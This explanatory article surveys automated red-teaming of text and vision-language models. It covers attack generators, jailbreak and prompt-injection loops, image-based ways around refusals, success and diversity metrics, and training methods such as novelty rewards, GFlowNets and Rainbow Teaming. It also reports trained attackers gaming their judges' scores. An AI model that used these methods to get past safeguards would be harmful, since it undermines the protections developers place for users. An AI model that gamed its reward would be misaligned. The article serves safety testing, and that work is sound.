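# Red-teaming multimodal models with learned and diverse attack generators

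## What an attack generator is and how it tests a multimodal model

Red-teaming an AI model means testing it by trying to make it misbehave. The practice comes from computer security, where a team acts as the attacker against its own side's systems. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or violence. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what this training should make it refuse. Red-teamers look for jailbreaks before release so that the developer can fix the weakness, or at least know about it.

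An attack generator is a program, usually an AI model itself, that produces many varied inputs designed to make another model, the target, break its safety rules. Early generators wrote text to attack text-only models. Newer ones also attack multimodal models, which take in or produce more than one kind of data, such as text, images or audio. Most of the research concerns vision-language models (VLMs), which take in images and text and answer in text.

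### Why developers automate the search

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write questions, put them to a 280-billion-parameter chatbot, and used a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a failure rate of 3.7 per cent. At that rate, three hundred hand-written questions would have drawn about eleven offensive replies.

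Developers also want attacks to train on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which announced the company's automated red-teamer, exercises with human testers take a long time to design and run, and produce too few attacks, with too little variety, to train a model against. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84 per cent of a set of prompt-injection scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human red-teamers. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that the target reads while doing a job for someone else.

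The gap is large, but it holds for scenarios that somebody had already laid out. In a footnote to *GPT-Red*, the technical paper on the same system, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) add that people may still think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that the machine would not consider. Earlier results hint at this too. Perez and colleagues found that 36 per cent of the questions in a set written by paid human adversaries were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3 to 19 per cent of the machine-written ones, and concluded that people and generators tend to find different failures.

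### The loop

Nearly all generators work in a loop. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes its core. An attacker A takes an attack goal g, the harmful behaviour it should elicit, and writes a prompt p. The target M answers p with a response y. A judge R, either a model or a person, scores y, and the attacker uses the score to change its next attempt. With a multimodal target, the loop must also produce an image, so the attacker writes a description and a drawing or editing tool turns it into a picture.

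In a harmless invented example, a puzzle magazine runs a VLM that it has trained to give readers crossword hints but never a full answer. The attack goal is to get the model to write out the answer to 7 across.

In the first round, the generator writes a blunt request for the answer and a one-line description of a picture. An image tool draws the picture, an empty grid with the clue beside it, and the assistant receives both the request and the picture. It declines and offers a hint. The judge, a model with the magazine's rule in its instructions, scores the response 0 out of 1 and notes an outright refusal. The generator receives that note, has the tool draw 7 across half filled in, and asks only whether the spelling is right so far. The assistant says yes and adds the next two letters, and the judge scores the response 0.5. In the third round, the generator keeps the spelling question and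 has the tool fill in more squares. The assistant confirms the spelling by writing out the whole word, the judge scores the response 1, and the generator moves on to another goal.

*TRUST-VLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds a system of this kind entirely from existing models. Llama 3.1, a language model, picks a specific activity within a category of harm and writes a text prompt and an image caption. Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator, draws the caption. Two moderation models then judge whether the target's reply is safe. If it is, a classifier identifies the type of reply, such as a refusal or a change of subject, and a fixed table supplies advice for that type. Llama 3.1 then rewrites the prompt and caption with that advice in its instructions. The wording and picture change during a round, but the activity stays the same.

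A generator can use feedback in different ways, and the choice considerably affects how varied its attacks remain. TRUST-VLM gives feedback to the writing model as text and never changes that model's weights (the numbers set by training). Perez and colleagues tried two other methods. One put earlier attempts into the generator's instructions as examples, choosing high-scoring ones more often. The other, reinforcement learning, adjusted the generator's weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

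### What images add

An attacker can use pictures as well as text, and the target's safety training may not cover pictures as well as it covers text. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, found that one way of disguising a request against Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on 40.9 per cent of goals in picture form and on 10.7 per cent in an equivalent text form.

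Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Safety Is Asymmetric*, offer a likely reason: developers have few examples of harmful images with which to train refusals, and images are more ambiguous than sentences. They also found that adding vision to a language model can weaken its existing refusals. They compared LLaVA, a VLM, with Vicuna, the text-only model it was built from. Given 400 harmful instructions as jailbreak prompts with no image, LLaVA complied markedly more often. Its developers had retrained the language model's weights when they added vision. The developers of Llama 3.2-Vision kept the language model's weights frozen, and Wang and colleagues argue that its text refusals should survive because the added layers contribute nothing when there is no image. They infer this from the design, and a single pair of older models is weak evidence for a general rule about retraining,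 but the mechanism is plausible.

Some meaning exists only in the combination of text and image. In the crossword case, a question about spelling and a photograph of a half-finished puzzle break no rule separately, but together they amount to a request for the answer. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats signals that look harmless in isolation but cause harm once the model combines them as a separate class of risk. A filter that checks the text and the image separately can pass both.

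*ARMS* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents an attack generator for vision-language models, points out that some failures arise only through the image input, so a generator that writes only text will miss them however long it runs.

All of this concerns targets that read images. When the target generates images instead, the attempt is usually a written prompt, and the harmful output is a picture, which the judge has to assess instead of text. Some attack generators also use image-generating models as tools. TRUST-VLM uses Stable Diffusion 3 this way. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red access to OpenAI's image generator for some of its training tasks and required it to submit only a finished image. Neither image-generating model was itself under test.

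### Access to the target

The attacker's access to the target model limits which methods it can use. The survey by Li and colleagues gives the standard terms for levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read answers. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as knowing the architecture or seeing the model's probabilities for each word of its answer.

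An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how each pixel of an image affects the output, then change thousands of pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. An attacker without the weights has to learn from the model's answers. Most generators that write readable text and recognisable pictures need only these answers, so they can test commercial models whose weights are secret. Perez and colleagues designed their method to work without access to the internals of either the target or the classifier.

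Papers use these labels more loosely than the survey does. Chen and colleagues call the access in TRUST-VLM grey-box. Their tester can bypass the filters that a company would normally put around the model, but it has no information about the target's architecture or parameters. Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red's access as black-box with a limited number of queries. Yet GPT-Red often receives the probabilities that the target gave to its own words, and sometimes a full record of what the target did after the attack, neither of which is available to an outsider typing into a chat window.

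### Counting successes

The main result reported is usually the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals, or of attempts, that the judge counts as successful. One of these rates can be several times the other. Suppose a generator makes five attempts at each of ten goals, and eight of the fifty attempts succeed, covering six different goals. The ASR is then 16 per cent by attempt and 60 per cent by goal.

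Researchers use both conventions, even within one project. In an experiment on how attacks improve with more queries, Wallace and colleagues measure the share of test instances on which at least one attack succeeds. OpenAI averages over all attempts when it charts how successive models resist GPT-Red. *TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026), which describes another generator for VLMs, divides successful attacks by total queries but allows up to five refinements of each test case, so a reader has to know whether a refinement counts as a new query.

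Those five refinements are the generator's attempt budget, which is the number of tries or refinement steps it gets for each goal. A bigger budget raises the per-goal ASR even if the generator is no better. If each try has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Tries that build on earlier ones can do better still. Wallace and colleagues gave the same attacking model the same number of queries either as separate attempts or as one sequence in which it could revise. The sequence did better, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. The gains from a bigger budget eventually run out, though. When Chen and colleagues varied the budget in TRUST-VLM from 0 to 50 refinements against one version of LLaVA, the success rate in most categories of harm reached roughly 90 per cent within ten refinements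 and then levelled off.

An attack success rate (ASR) is always relative to a judge, and the choice of judge affects it as much as the budget does. Li, Li and Shao use Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that labels a response safe or unsafe. TRUST-VLM counts an attack as successful if either of its two judges flags the response, a looser standard than requiring both. Beutel and colleagues use a moderation model that returns a numerical score, with a threshold of 0.5. Every such judge makes mistakes, and a generator that learns from a judge's scores may learn to exploit them.

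### Measuring variety

A generator judged only on success could do well by repeating one working attack. Researchers therefore also report diversity, which is how much the generated attacks differ from one another, and they usually measure it separately for text and images.

The common diversity score for text is one minus the average Self-BLEU. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, scores from 0 to 1 how many of a text's word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU computes this score for each generated text, using all the others as references, and averages the results. For example, "check the spelling of this word" and "check the spelling of that clue" each have five pairs of neighbouring words, three of which occur in both. Counting only pairs, the overlap is 0.6 and the diversity is 0.4.

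Self-BLEU scores depend on how they are computed, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. In *Texygen* (2018), the benchmark that introduced Self-BLEU, the same text generator scores 0.950 with sequences of up to two words and 0.489 with sequences of up to five. The score also depends on the number of texts, because each additional text is another chance of a match. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) controls for this by averaging the scores of 100 random subsets of equal size from each method's attacks. TRUST-VLM reports a text diversity of 0.88, and *VERA-V* (2025), which describes a generator of paired text and image prompts, reports a Self-BLEU of about 0.44 (a diversity of 0.56), but these two figures alone do not show which generator produces more varied text.

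The usual diversity score for a set of images is one minus the average cosine similarity between their CLIP embeddings. CLIP is a model that turns each picture into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives pictures with similar content similar lists. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. If three pictures have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.7 and the diversity is 0.3. TRUST-VLM scored 0.50, while an older collection of test images, partly gathered from websites, scored 0.52. Chen and colleagues suspect that their single image generator produces images that are too similar.

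Some studies apply the same cosine method to text, with a text embedding in place of CLIP. This can detect that two attacks are close in meaning even when they share few words, which Self-BLEU cannot. Neither score captures everything a tester means by variety. Beutel and colleagues give the example of two attacks that pursue different harms but both request a satirical newspaper column, so their goals differ while their strategy, the general way of attacking, is the same.

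### Mode collapse and coverage

Generators that learn from success tend to become repetitive, a problem called mode collapse. Once an attempt works, training makes similar attempts more likely, and because these also work, the generator soon produces little else. Perez and colleagues saw this when reinforcement learning raised their generator's success rate from 3.7 per cent to over 40 per cent. After training, 78 per cent of its questions contained the word "invisible", and most of those were variations on what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Beutel and colleagues also used plain reinforcement learning to train an attacker against GPT-4 Turbo. It succeeded 96 per cent of the time but scored only 0.02 for diversity on the cosine measure. Without the training, the same attacker scored 0.24 for diversity and succeeded 1 per cent of the time.

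Chen and colleagues describe attackers against VLMs as reusing a few prompt templates or visual edits even when the type of harm changes. The choice of target can also narrow the range of attacks. In early experiments by Wallace and colleagues, training against a single model often led the attacker to settle on a narrow class of attacks, whereas training against a varied set of models led it to search for each one's particular weakness. Self-BLEU does not reliably detect this narrowing, because *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey of such measures, cites work that found it weak at detecting mode collapse.

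Avoiding collapse does not guarantee coverage, the share of the target's actual weaknesses that the attacks reach. Diversity measures only how much the attacks differ from each other. If the crossword assistant has four separate flaws, a hundred differently worded attempts could all exploit the same one, giving high diversity but coverage of one in four. Four attempts in nearly the same words could happen to hit all four. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025), a study of text generators, notes a related problem with embedding scores, which is that spreading attacks out by embedding does not necessarily produce a variety of attack styles or kinds of risk.

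Testers want to measure coverage, but they can't because nobody has a full list of a model's weaknesses. They use diversity as a rough substitute, reasoning that a narrow set of attacks will almost certainly miss some weaknesses and make the target look safer than it is. Perez and colleagues wrote that if no test case draws a harmful reply, that is evidence of low risk on the kind of cases tested, and a different generator would have tested different ones.

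## Training a text attacker to vary its attacks: novelty rewards and proportional sampling

The main remedies for mode collapse come from research on text-only models. One gives the attacker extra reward for attacks that differ from earlier ones. Another trains the attacker to use many attacks, each in proportion to its success, instead of only the best one. Both ideas reappear in generators for vision-language models. RedDiffuser and MAMJ use reinforcement learning to train attacks that include images, and VERA-V learns a probability distribution over paired text and image prompts.

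### Why plain reinforcement learning settles on one attack

The attacker's reward, R(y), is the judge's score for the target's response y to a prompt x. Plain reinforcement learning raises the average reward, which includes no bonus for variety. Suppose the attacker has found three families of attack, A, B and C, which succeed 90, 80 and 30 per cent of the time. If it splits its attempts evenly between A and B, it succeeds 85 per cent of the time. Moving any attempt from B to A raises that rate, so the attacker with the highest average reward uses only A. A developer who fixed A after such a test would leave B open, although B works nearly as well.

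*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) adds a second reason, which is that the reward does not encourage the attacker to try new prompts. Even an attacker that still chooses its words partly at random can keep drawing from the same few prompts.

Perez and colleagues foresaw the collapse and added a penalty to prevent it. The attacker then maximises

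E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E means the average, π is the attacker and π_ref is the language model it started as. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attacker's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the prompts readable and preserves some variety, at a price. The run in which 78 per cent of questions contained "invisible" had the weakest penalty that Perez and colleagues tried. Their strongest produced questions about as varied, and about as effective, as those of paid human adversaries. When Hong and colleagues varied β in their own experiments, a higher value made attacks more varied and less successful, and no value did well on both. A strong penalty holds the attacker close to a model that was never good at attacking.

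### Rewarding novelty

Hong and colleagues borrowed their remedy from research on exploration, in which a learning system earns extra reward for reaching situations it has not met before. Their attacker maximises the average of

R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ_E · log π(x) + λ₁ · B_SelfBLEU(x) + λ₂ · B_cos(x)

where the λs are weights that the researchers choose. The term with log π(x) is an entropy bonus. It is large when the attacker gave the prompt a low probability, so it favours an attacker that stays random. The two B terms reward novelty by comparing the prompt with all those the attacker has already written in training. B_SelfBLEU is the negative of the Self-BLEU score, and B_cos is the negative of the summed cosine similarities between embeddings. Each time the attacker returns to an old attack, the store of past prompts holds more like it and the reward falls.

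The attacker was a version of GPT-2 with only 137 million parameters. In one task, it added a few words to a truncated film review, and the target, another GPT-2, continued the text. With the new reward, the attacker elicited about as many toxic continuations as with plain reinforcement learning, but its prompts were much more varied. In a second task, the attacker wrote instructions for two models trained to follow them, and the new reward made its attacks both more successful and more diverse. Hong and colleagues suggest that effective instructions are harder to find, so better exploration helps more.

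Most of the gain in diversity seems to come from the memory of past prompts. The entropy bonus alone raised embedding diversity slightly and left Self-BLEU diversity unchanged. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random, helped but fell well short of the full method. Rewarding variety in the target's responses also helped but fell well short, because old prompts can keep producing varied responses.

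Meta had trained Llama 2 7B Chat to avoid toxic output, and the model had scored zero per cent toxic on a standard set of prompts. The small attacker still found 196 prompts whose responses a classifier flagged as toxic. Some of these are the classifier's mistakes. In two of the four exchanges that Hong and colleagues print, the model responded that college football is not a real activity and that children cannot do anything for their parents. The classifier put the probability of toxicity at 51 and 85 per cent, but both responses are silly rather than toxic. A novelty reward can inflate the count because it rewards the attacker for finding many different mistakes of this kind.

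In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) later trained a novelty-rewarded attacker against the same Llama 2 model, with Llama Guard as the judge. The attacker found no successful prompts. The change of judge is an obvious possible cause, though other settings may also have differed. Hong and colleagues warn that the novelty weights need tuning, because too much weight on novelty can overwhelm the reward for success.

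### Giving each attack its own goal

Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI built a system that draws up a varied list of attack goals and then trains one attacker to pursue them all, so variety depends less on the training.

A language model produces the goals. It can write hundreds more from a couple of examples, or convert an existing collection of conversations, such as one in which human red-teamers tried to get harmful answers from Anthropic's models. For each goal, the model writes an instruction and a criterion for success. The instruction also serves as an example attack. These examples almost never work on the target, but they only need to differ from one another.

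The criterion for each goal becomes a yes-or-no question for a judge, and the reward is the probability the judge gives to "yes". For example, one harmless goal is to make the target urge its user to exercise every day, so the judge decides whether the response does that. This rule-based reward lets the attacker train on goals for which nobody has built a classifier. The attacker also gets a reward for attacks whose embeddings are close to that of the example attack for the goal. Because the examples are far apart, this keeps the attacks apart as well.

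Attacks with different goals can still share one tactic, such as the request for a satirical column. Beutel and colleagues therefore have the attacker make several attempts in a row at each goal, five during training, with its earlier attempts and their results in view. From the second attempt on, it earns a diversity reward:

R_div = 1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier attempt)

In one version, this similarity covers only style. The researchers find the directions in embedding space that the example attacks span, subtract each new attack's component along those directions, and compare what is left. This removes most of the subject matter, so two attacks that use the same trick on different topics count as similar.

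The last step multiplies the rewards for success, closeness to the example, difference and brevity. The reward for brevity discourages padding, which can easily make a prompt look original. Multiplying penalizes attacks that neglect any one aim. If the rewards were added, an attack scoring 1 for success and 0 for difference would tie with one scoring 0.5 on both. When they are multiplied, the first attack scores 0 and the second scores 0.25.

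In both tests, the target was GPT-4 Turbo and the attackers were GPT-3.5-sized models without safety training. One test used indirect prompt injection, with goals such as making the target insert a link or answer in an odd style. The attacker trained on instructions hidden in web pages and was tested on 1,102 new goals with instructions hidden in the output of software tools. The test could not include plain reinforcement learning or the novelty method because no single classifier can tell whether a response followed an injected instruction.

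The untrained attacker succeeded 2 per cent of the time. Training with single attempts raised this to 32 per cent. Training with several attempts raised it to 42 per cent, or to 35 per cent with the style-only comparison. Overall diversity stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 because the goals already supplied it. Style diversity was 0.56 with single attempts, 0.50 with several attempts and 0.62 with the style-only comparison.

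The other test was jailbreaking, with 654 test goals and success measured with OpenAI's moderation model. Diversity here is the cosine measure, and the figures for trained attackers are averages over three training runs.

| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
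| Novelty reward of Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Per-goal rewards, single attempts | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Per-goal rewards, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Several attempts, style-only comparison | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The per-goal attackers succeed somewhat less often than the other trained attackers but produce much more varied attacks, though none comes close to the variety of the untrained attacker. The novelty result is unreliable, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points across three runs. A human reader also found the novelty-trained attacker's attacks fairly uniform, regardless of their diversity score.

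For jailbreaks, the success reward was an average of the per-goal judgement and the moderation score, and the attackers mostly learned to raise the moderation score. They usually got GPT-4 Turbo to produce something the moderation model flagged, but rarely the harm the goal specified. The success rate by the goal's own criterion was 15 per cent with single attempts and 3 per cent with several. The prompt-injection test avoided this problem because the per-goal judgement was its only measure of success. In a further comparison, with one run per setting, closeness to the example attack contributed more to diversity than the per-goal reward did.

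OpenAI has continued to train attackers by reinforcement learning. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using one to find prompt injections against the company's browser agent, and GPT-Red followed in 2026. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) treats both the novelty reward and OpenAI's method as solutions to the loss of attack diversity, and investigates what causes it instead.

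### Sampling attacks in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues changed the attacker's objective by training it as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to produce each possible object with a probability proportional to its reward. Researchers had already used GFlowNets to design molecules and biological sequences.

The three families of attack, A, B and C, have rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, which add up to 2.0. A proportional sampler therefore uses A 45 per cent of the time, B 40 per cent and C 15 per cent. Its success rate is 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.3, or 77 per cent. This is 13 percentage points lower than using A alone, but it reveals two more weaknesses.

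Raising the rewards to a power before sampling makes the attacker behave more like the maximiser again. With the tenth power, the sampler uses A about 76 per cent of the time and B about 24 per cent, and almost never uses C. The success rate rises to about 88 per cent.

This example treats each family as a single item, but a real attacker samples individual prompts. If A and B worked equally well but B had ten times as many possible wordings, the attacker would sample from B ten times as often. Proportional sampling therefore does not guarantee an even spread over kinds of attack.

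The reward that Lee and colleagues use has two factors:

R(x) = exp( (1/β) · E[log p(toxic | x, y)] ) · p_ref(x)^(1/γ)

The first factor depends on the probability that the judge assigns to the target's response being toxic. If every response to a prompt gets the same score p, this factor is p^(1/β), so β = 1 gives p itself and β = 0.1 gives its tenth power. (This β is not the penalty weight above.) The second factor is the probability that the original language model would write such a prompt. It discourages gibberish, and the constant γ controls how strongly.

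Training minimises a quantity called the trajectory balance loss:

L(x) = ( log [ Z · p_θ(x) / R(x) ] )²

Here p_θ(x) is the attacker's probability of writing prompt x, found by multiplying its probabilities for each successive token (a word or piece of a word). Z is the total reward of all possible prompts. It can't be computed directly, so the training learns an estimate of it. The loss is zero when p_θ(x) equals R(x)/Z, which is proportional sampling. In the example, with Z = 2, an attacker that used B 60 per cent of the time would have a loss on B of (log 1.5)², or about 0.16. Training would lower B's share until it reached 40 per cent, where the loss is zero.

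The formula holds for any prompt, whatever its source, so the attacker can keep learning from stored attempts. Lee and colleagues mix these with new prompts that the attacker writes at varying levels of randomness. They note that for text the method is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, so it is more similar to the novelty method than the different vocabulary suggests.

### Refitting the attacker on its successes

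The GFlowNet worked well against GPT-2 and Dolly, which had little safety training. Successful prompts were rare against better-defended models, and the two constants became hard to balance. Too much weight on the judge's score leads the attacker towards gibberish that the judge wrongly scores highly, while too much on fluency produces natural but harmless prompts. Only 11.6 per cent of the GFlowNet's prompts succeeded against Gemma 2B, a small Google model with safety training.

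Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They save the prompts that the attacker writes during GFlowNet training and keep those that pass thresholds for toxicity and fluency. They then discard the trained attacker and train the original language model to imitate the saved prompts, giving each one equal weight to smooth out the peaks in the reward. The attacker's success rate against Gemma 2B rose to 85.2 per cent.

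Across five targets, this two-stage attacker was the only one that consistently combined high success with high diversity. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, it succeeded 62.7 per cent of the time, with an average cosine distance of 0.68 between prompts. For that target, GFlowNet training took 42 hours and the refit about two more, while the novelty-rewarded attacker took more than four days.

Varied attacks were also more useful against other models. Lee and colleagues tested 1,024 prompts from each attacker trained against Gemma 2B on ten models not used in its training. The two-stage attacker's prompts succeeded 23 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Plain reinforcement learning, which had scored 98.5 per cent on Gemma 2B, scored 90.8 per cent on Mistral 7B and 0 per cent on the other nine. Its prompts were nearly identical, so those ten results effectively test a single attack.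 In a separate test, 65 per cent of the prompts that a two-stage attacker had learned against Llama 2 also worked on GPT-4o.

To attack a new model, a tester can rescore the saved prompts on that model and repeat only the second stage. Lee and colleagues also used the attacks for safety tuning, and the tuned model resisted attacks from the other reinforcement-learning generators.

### How a GFlowNet can collapse

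A perfectly trained GFlowNet samples in proportion to reward, but real training can fall well short of that. In work outside red-teaming, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*) trained GPT-2 to expand short, harmless image descriptions so that Stable Diffusion would draw more attractive pictures. With an ordinary GFlowNet, the expanded descriptions grew more alike as training went on.

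Over the same period, a growing share of the network's neurons went dormant, hardly responding to any input. Yun, Zhang and colleagues argue that this left the model less able to learn new patterns. They also blame the timing of the reward, which arrives only once a prompt is complete and gives little indication of which words contributed to it.

They periodically reset the last layer of the part of the network that estimates future rewards, replayed high-scoring old prompts more often, and gave credit for partly written prompts. With all three changes, diversity on one set of image captions reached 0.32. It was 0.27 without the resets, 0.22 without the extra replay, and 0.16 without credit for partial prompts. The resets did reduce the number of dormant neurons, but on these figures, rewarding only finished prompts was the bigger problem.

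Red-teaming studies have also found narrowing, sometimes in a form that the usual diversity score misses. In *Active Attacks* (2025), Yun, St-Charles and colleagues report that prompts from a GFlowNet attacker had a high average cosine distance yet clustered in a few categories of harm. Three of the examples they print are different ways of asking how to find out where somebody lives. To counter this, they periodically safety-tune the target on the attacks found so far, so that those attacks stop earning reward, and restart the attacker from scratch. Diversity rose over five rounds and then levelled off, and the method added about 6 per cent to training time.

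*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) traces the instability partly to Z, which is hard to estimate over so many possible prompts. Its loss compares prompts in pairs, so Z cancels out. For the three families, the attacker would only have to learn to use A and B in the ratio 9 to 8, and likewise for the other pairs. The method ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, where the difference may be noise, and replaces the fluency factor with a filter that rejects a prompt if its least likely words are too improbable.

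To measure variety, they grouped the successful prompts among 1,024 attempts by similarity and counted the groups. Plain reinforcement learning produced 3 groups, the novelty reward 4, an ordinary GFlowNet about 18, and the new method 134. The new loss accounts for only part of that gain. In a separate comparison, replacing the fluency factor with the filter raised an ordinary GFlowNet's count from 14 groups to 67. The pairwise loss raised it to 108, and ignoring near-equal pairs raised it to 121. Much of the apparent collapse in variety therefore came from the fluency factor, which kept the attacker too close to its starting model.

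The same experiment included an untrained model that was given a few example attacks in its instructions. It succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for the ordinary GFlowNet. But its roughly two dozen successful attacks fell into 21 groups, slightly more groups than the GFlowNet covered with over nine hundred successes.

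## Rainbow Teaming: filling a grid of attack types

Rainbow Teaming gets variety from its archive, a grid of past attacks sorted by type. It keeps the attacker's weights fixed, whereas the methods described so far get variety from how they train the attacker. The archive keeps the strongest attack of each type, so one very effective attack cannot displace attacks of other types. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method for text-only models. Several later generators use a similar grid, including ARMS, which stores its memory of past attacks in one.

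### Keeping the best of each type

Ordinary optimisation looks for the one solution x with the highest fitness f(x), a measure of quality. Quality-diversity search, which comes from evolutionary computing, adds a function d(x) that describes what type of solution x is. For every type z, it looks for the fittest x with d(x) = z.

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015, does this with a grid that has one cell for each type. The program puts some random solutions in the grid, then repeatedly picks one, alters a copy, and measures the fitness and type of the result. If the cell for that type is empty or holds a less fit solution, the new solution goes there, so solutions compete only with others of the same type.

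In Rainbow Teaming, the solutions are prompts. One axis of the grid is the risk category, such as fraud or self-harm, and the other is the attack style, such as role play or slang. Each axis has ten values, so the grid has 100 cells.

At each iteration, the program picks a stored attack at random as the parent and separately picks a destination cell. A language model called the mutator rewrites the parent twice, once to fit the destination's risk category and once to fit its style. If the result is too similar to the parent (a BLEU score above 0.6), the program discards it. Otherwise, the target responds to it, and a judge model decides whether this response is more harmful than the target's response to the attack currently in the cell. If it is, the new attack replaces the current one.

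Standard MAP-Elites alters a solution and then classifies it. Samvelyan and colleagues choose the type first, partly because a classifier would make mistakes and partly because the mutator might otherwise neglect whole categories. Choosing first also lets the program favour cells whose current attack is weak. (The formula in their pseudocode has the opposite sign and would favour cells with strong attacks, which contradicts both the text and the comment beside the formula.) The drawback is that nothing checks whether the rewritten prompt belongs in its intended cell.

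The judge compares two responses instead of scoring each one, because language models agree with people more often on comparisons. A fixed scale also has a maximum, and the program can't detect improvement beyond it.

### Two iterations on a small grid

For example, a grid might have risk categories 1, 2 and 3 and styles X, Y and Z. It starts with attack P in cell 1X, Q in 2Y and R in 3Z. P works well, while Q and R barely work.

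In the first iteration, the program picks P as the parent and cell 2Z as the destination. The mutator rewrites P to concern risk 2, then puts the result into style Z. The new attack, S, has a BLEU score of 0.4 against P, so it passes the filter and goes to the target. Cell 2Z is empty, so S fills it without a comparison, however weak S is.

In the second iteration, the program picks S as the parent and 3Z as the destination, because R, the prompt currently in 3Z, is weak. The mutator changes the risk to 3 and keeps style Z, producing T. The judge compares the responses to T and R four times, swapping their order to cancel any preference based on position. It finds the response to T more harmful three times, so T replaces R.

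| | Style X | Style Y | Style Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk 1 | P | empty | empty |
| Risk 2 | empty | Q | S (added in iteration 1) |
| Risk 3 | empty | empty | T (replaced R in iteration 2) |

T may still be much weaker than P. A search for the single best attack would have discarded T, but Rainbow Teaming only required it to beat R. T descends from P through S, although T and P differ in both risk and style. Samvelyan and colleagues use the term "stepping stones" for attacks that lead to others in this way.

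### What the original study found

Samvelyan and colleagues used Llama 2 70B as both mutator and judge and ran 2,000 iterations against each target. They then used GPT-4 to measure the share of stored prompts that drew an unsafe response. The share was about 92 per cent for Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B, and 98 per cent for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B.

These rates count only the attacks that remained in the grid. Each iteration handled a batch of at least 16 prompts, so a run produced at least 32,000 candidates for 100 cells, an average of at least 320 per cell. The 92 per cent is therefore closer to a success rate per goal when many attempts are allowed than to a success rate per attempt.

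The goals were also broad, since GPT-4 counted any unsafe response as a success. Samvelyan and colleagues also aimed 1,000 prompts at 100 specific harmful behaviours from a benchmark called JailbreakBench, allowing four responses to each prompt. The prompts succeeded on 7 of the 100 behaviours according to the benchmark's own classifier, and on 41 according to Llama Guard. PAIR, which refines prompts for one goal at a time, succeeded on 1 and 11 respectively when it used the same mutator model. Rainbow Teaming did better by both measures, but a tester checking for one particular behaviour should expect a success rate far below 92 per cent.

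The full method did better than two simpler versions, one that generated every prompt from scratch and one that rewrote attacks only within their own cells. This suggests that an attack found for one kind of harm often needs only small changes to work for another.

The grid can easily fill with near-copies. Without the similarity filter, 99 per cent of the stored prompts succeeded, but their Self-BLEU was 0.79. With the filter, the success rate was 92 per cent and Self-BLEU was 0.42. The grid had the same hundred labels both times, so much of the variety in wording came from the filter.

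On average, attacks were about half as successful on other models as on the model they were developed on, and they transferred better from safer models to less safe ones than in the other direction. Attacks developed on Llama 2 worked on Mistral 64 per cent of the time, but attacks developed on Mistral worked on Llama 2 only 1 per cent of the time.

### More attacks per cell, and scores instead of comparisons

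A 100-cell grid with one attack per cell holds at most 100 attacks. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold any number. Its mutator writes 20 candidates at a time, and the Llama Guard 3 1B classifier estimates the probability that the response to each one is unsafe. A candidate is added to the cell if that probability is above 0.6. Scoring 20 candidates this way takes 20 judgements, whereas comparing each of them with 100 stored attacks would take 2,000.

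Against Ministral 8B, the method collected about 10,400 distinct prompts, which were similarly diverse, as measured by Self-BLEU, to Rainbow Teaming's 100. To compare success rates fairly, Dang and colleagues took only the highest-scoring prompt from each cell. In one test on Ministral 8B, 95.6 per cent of these succeeded, compared with 54.4 per cent for Rainbow Teaming. In another, on Gemma 2 9B, the rates were 89.0 and 2.8 per cent. The new method was faster on two of the four targets and slower on the other two.

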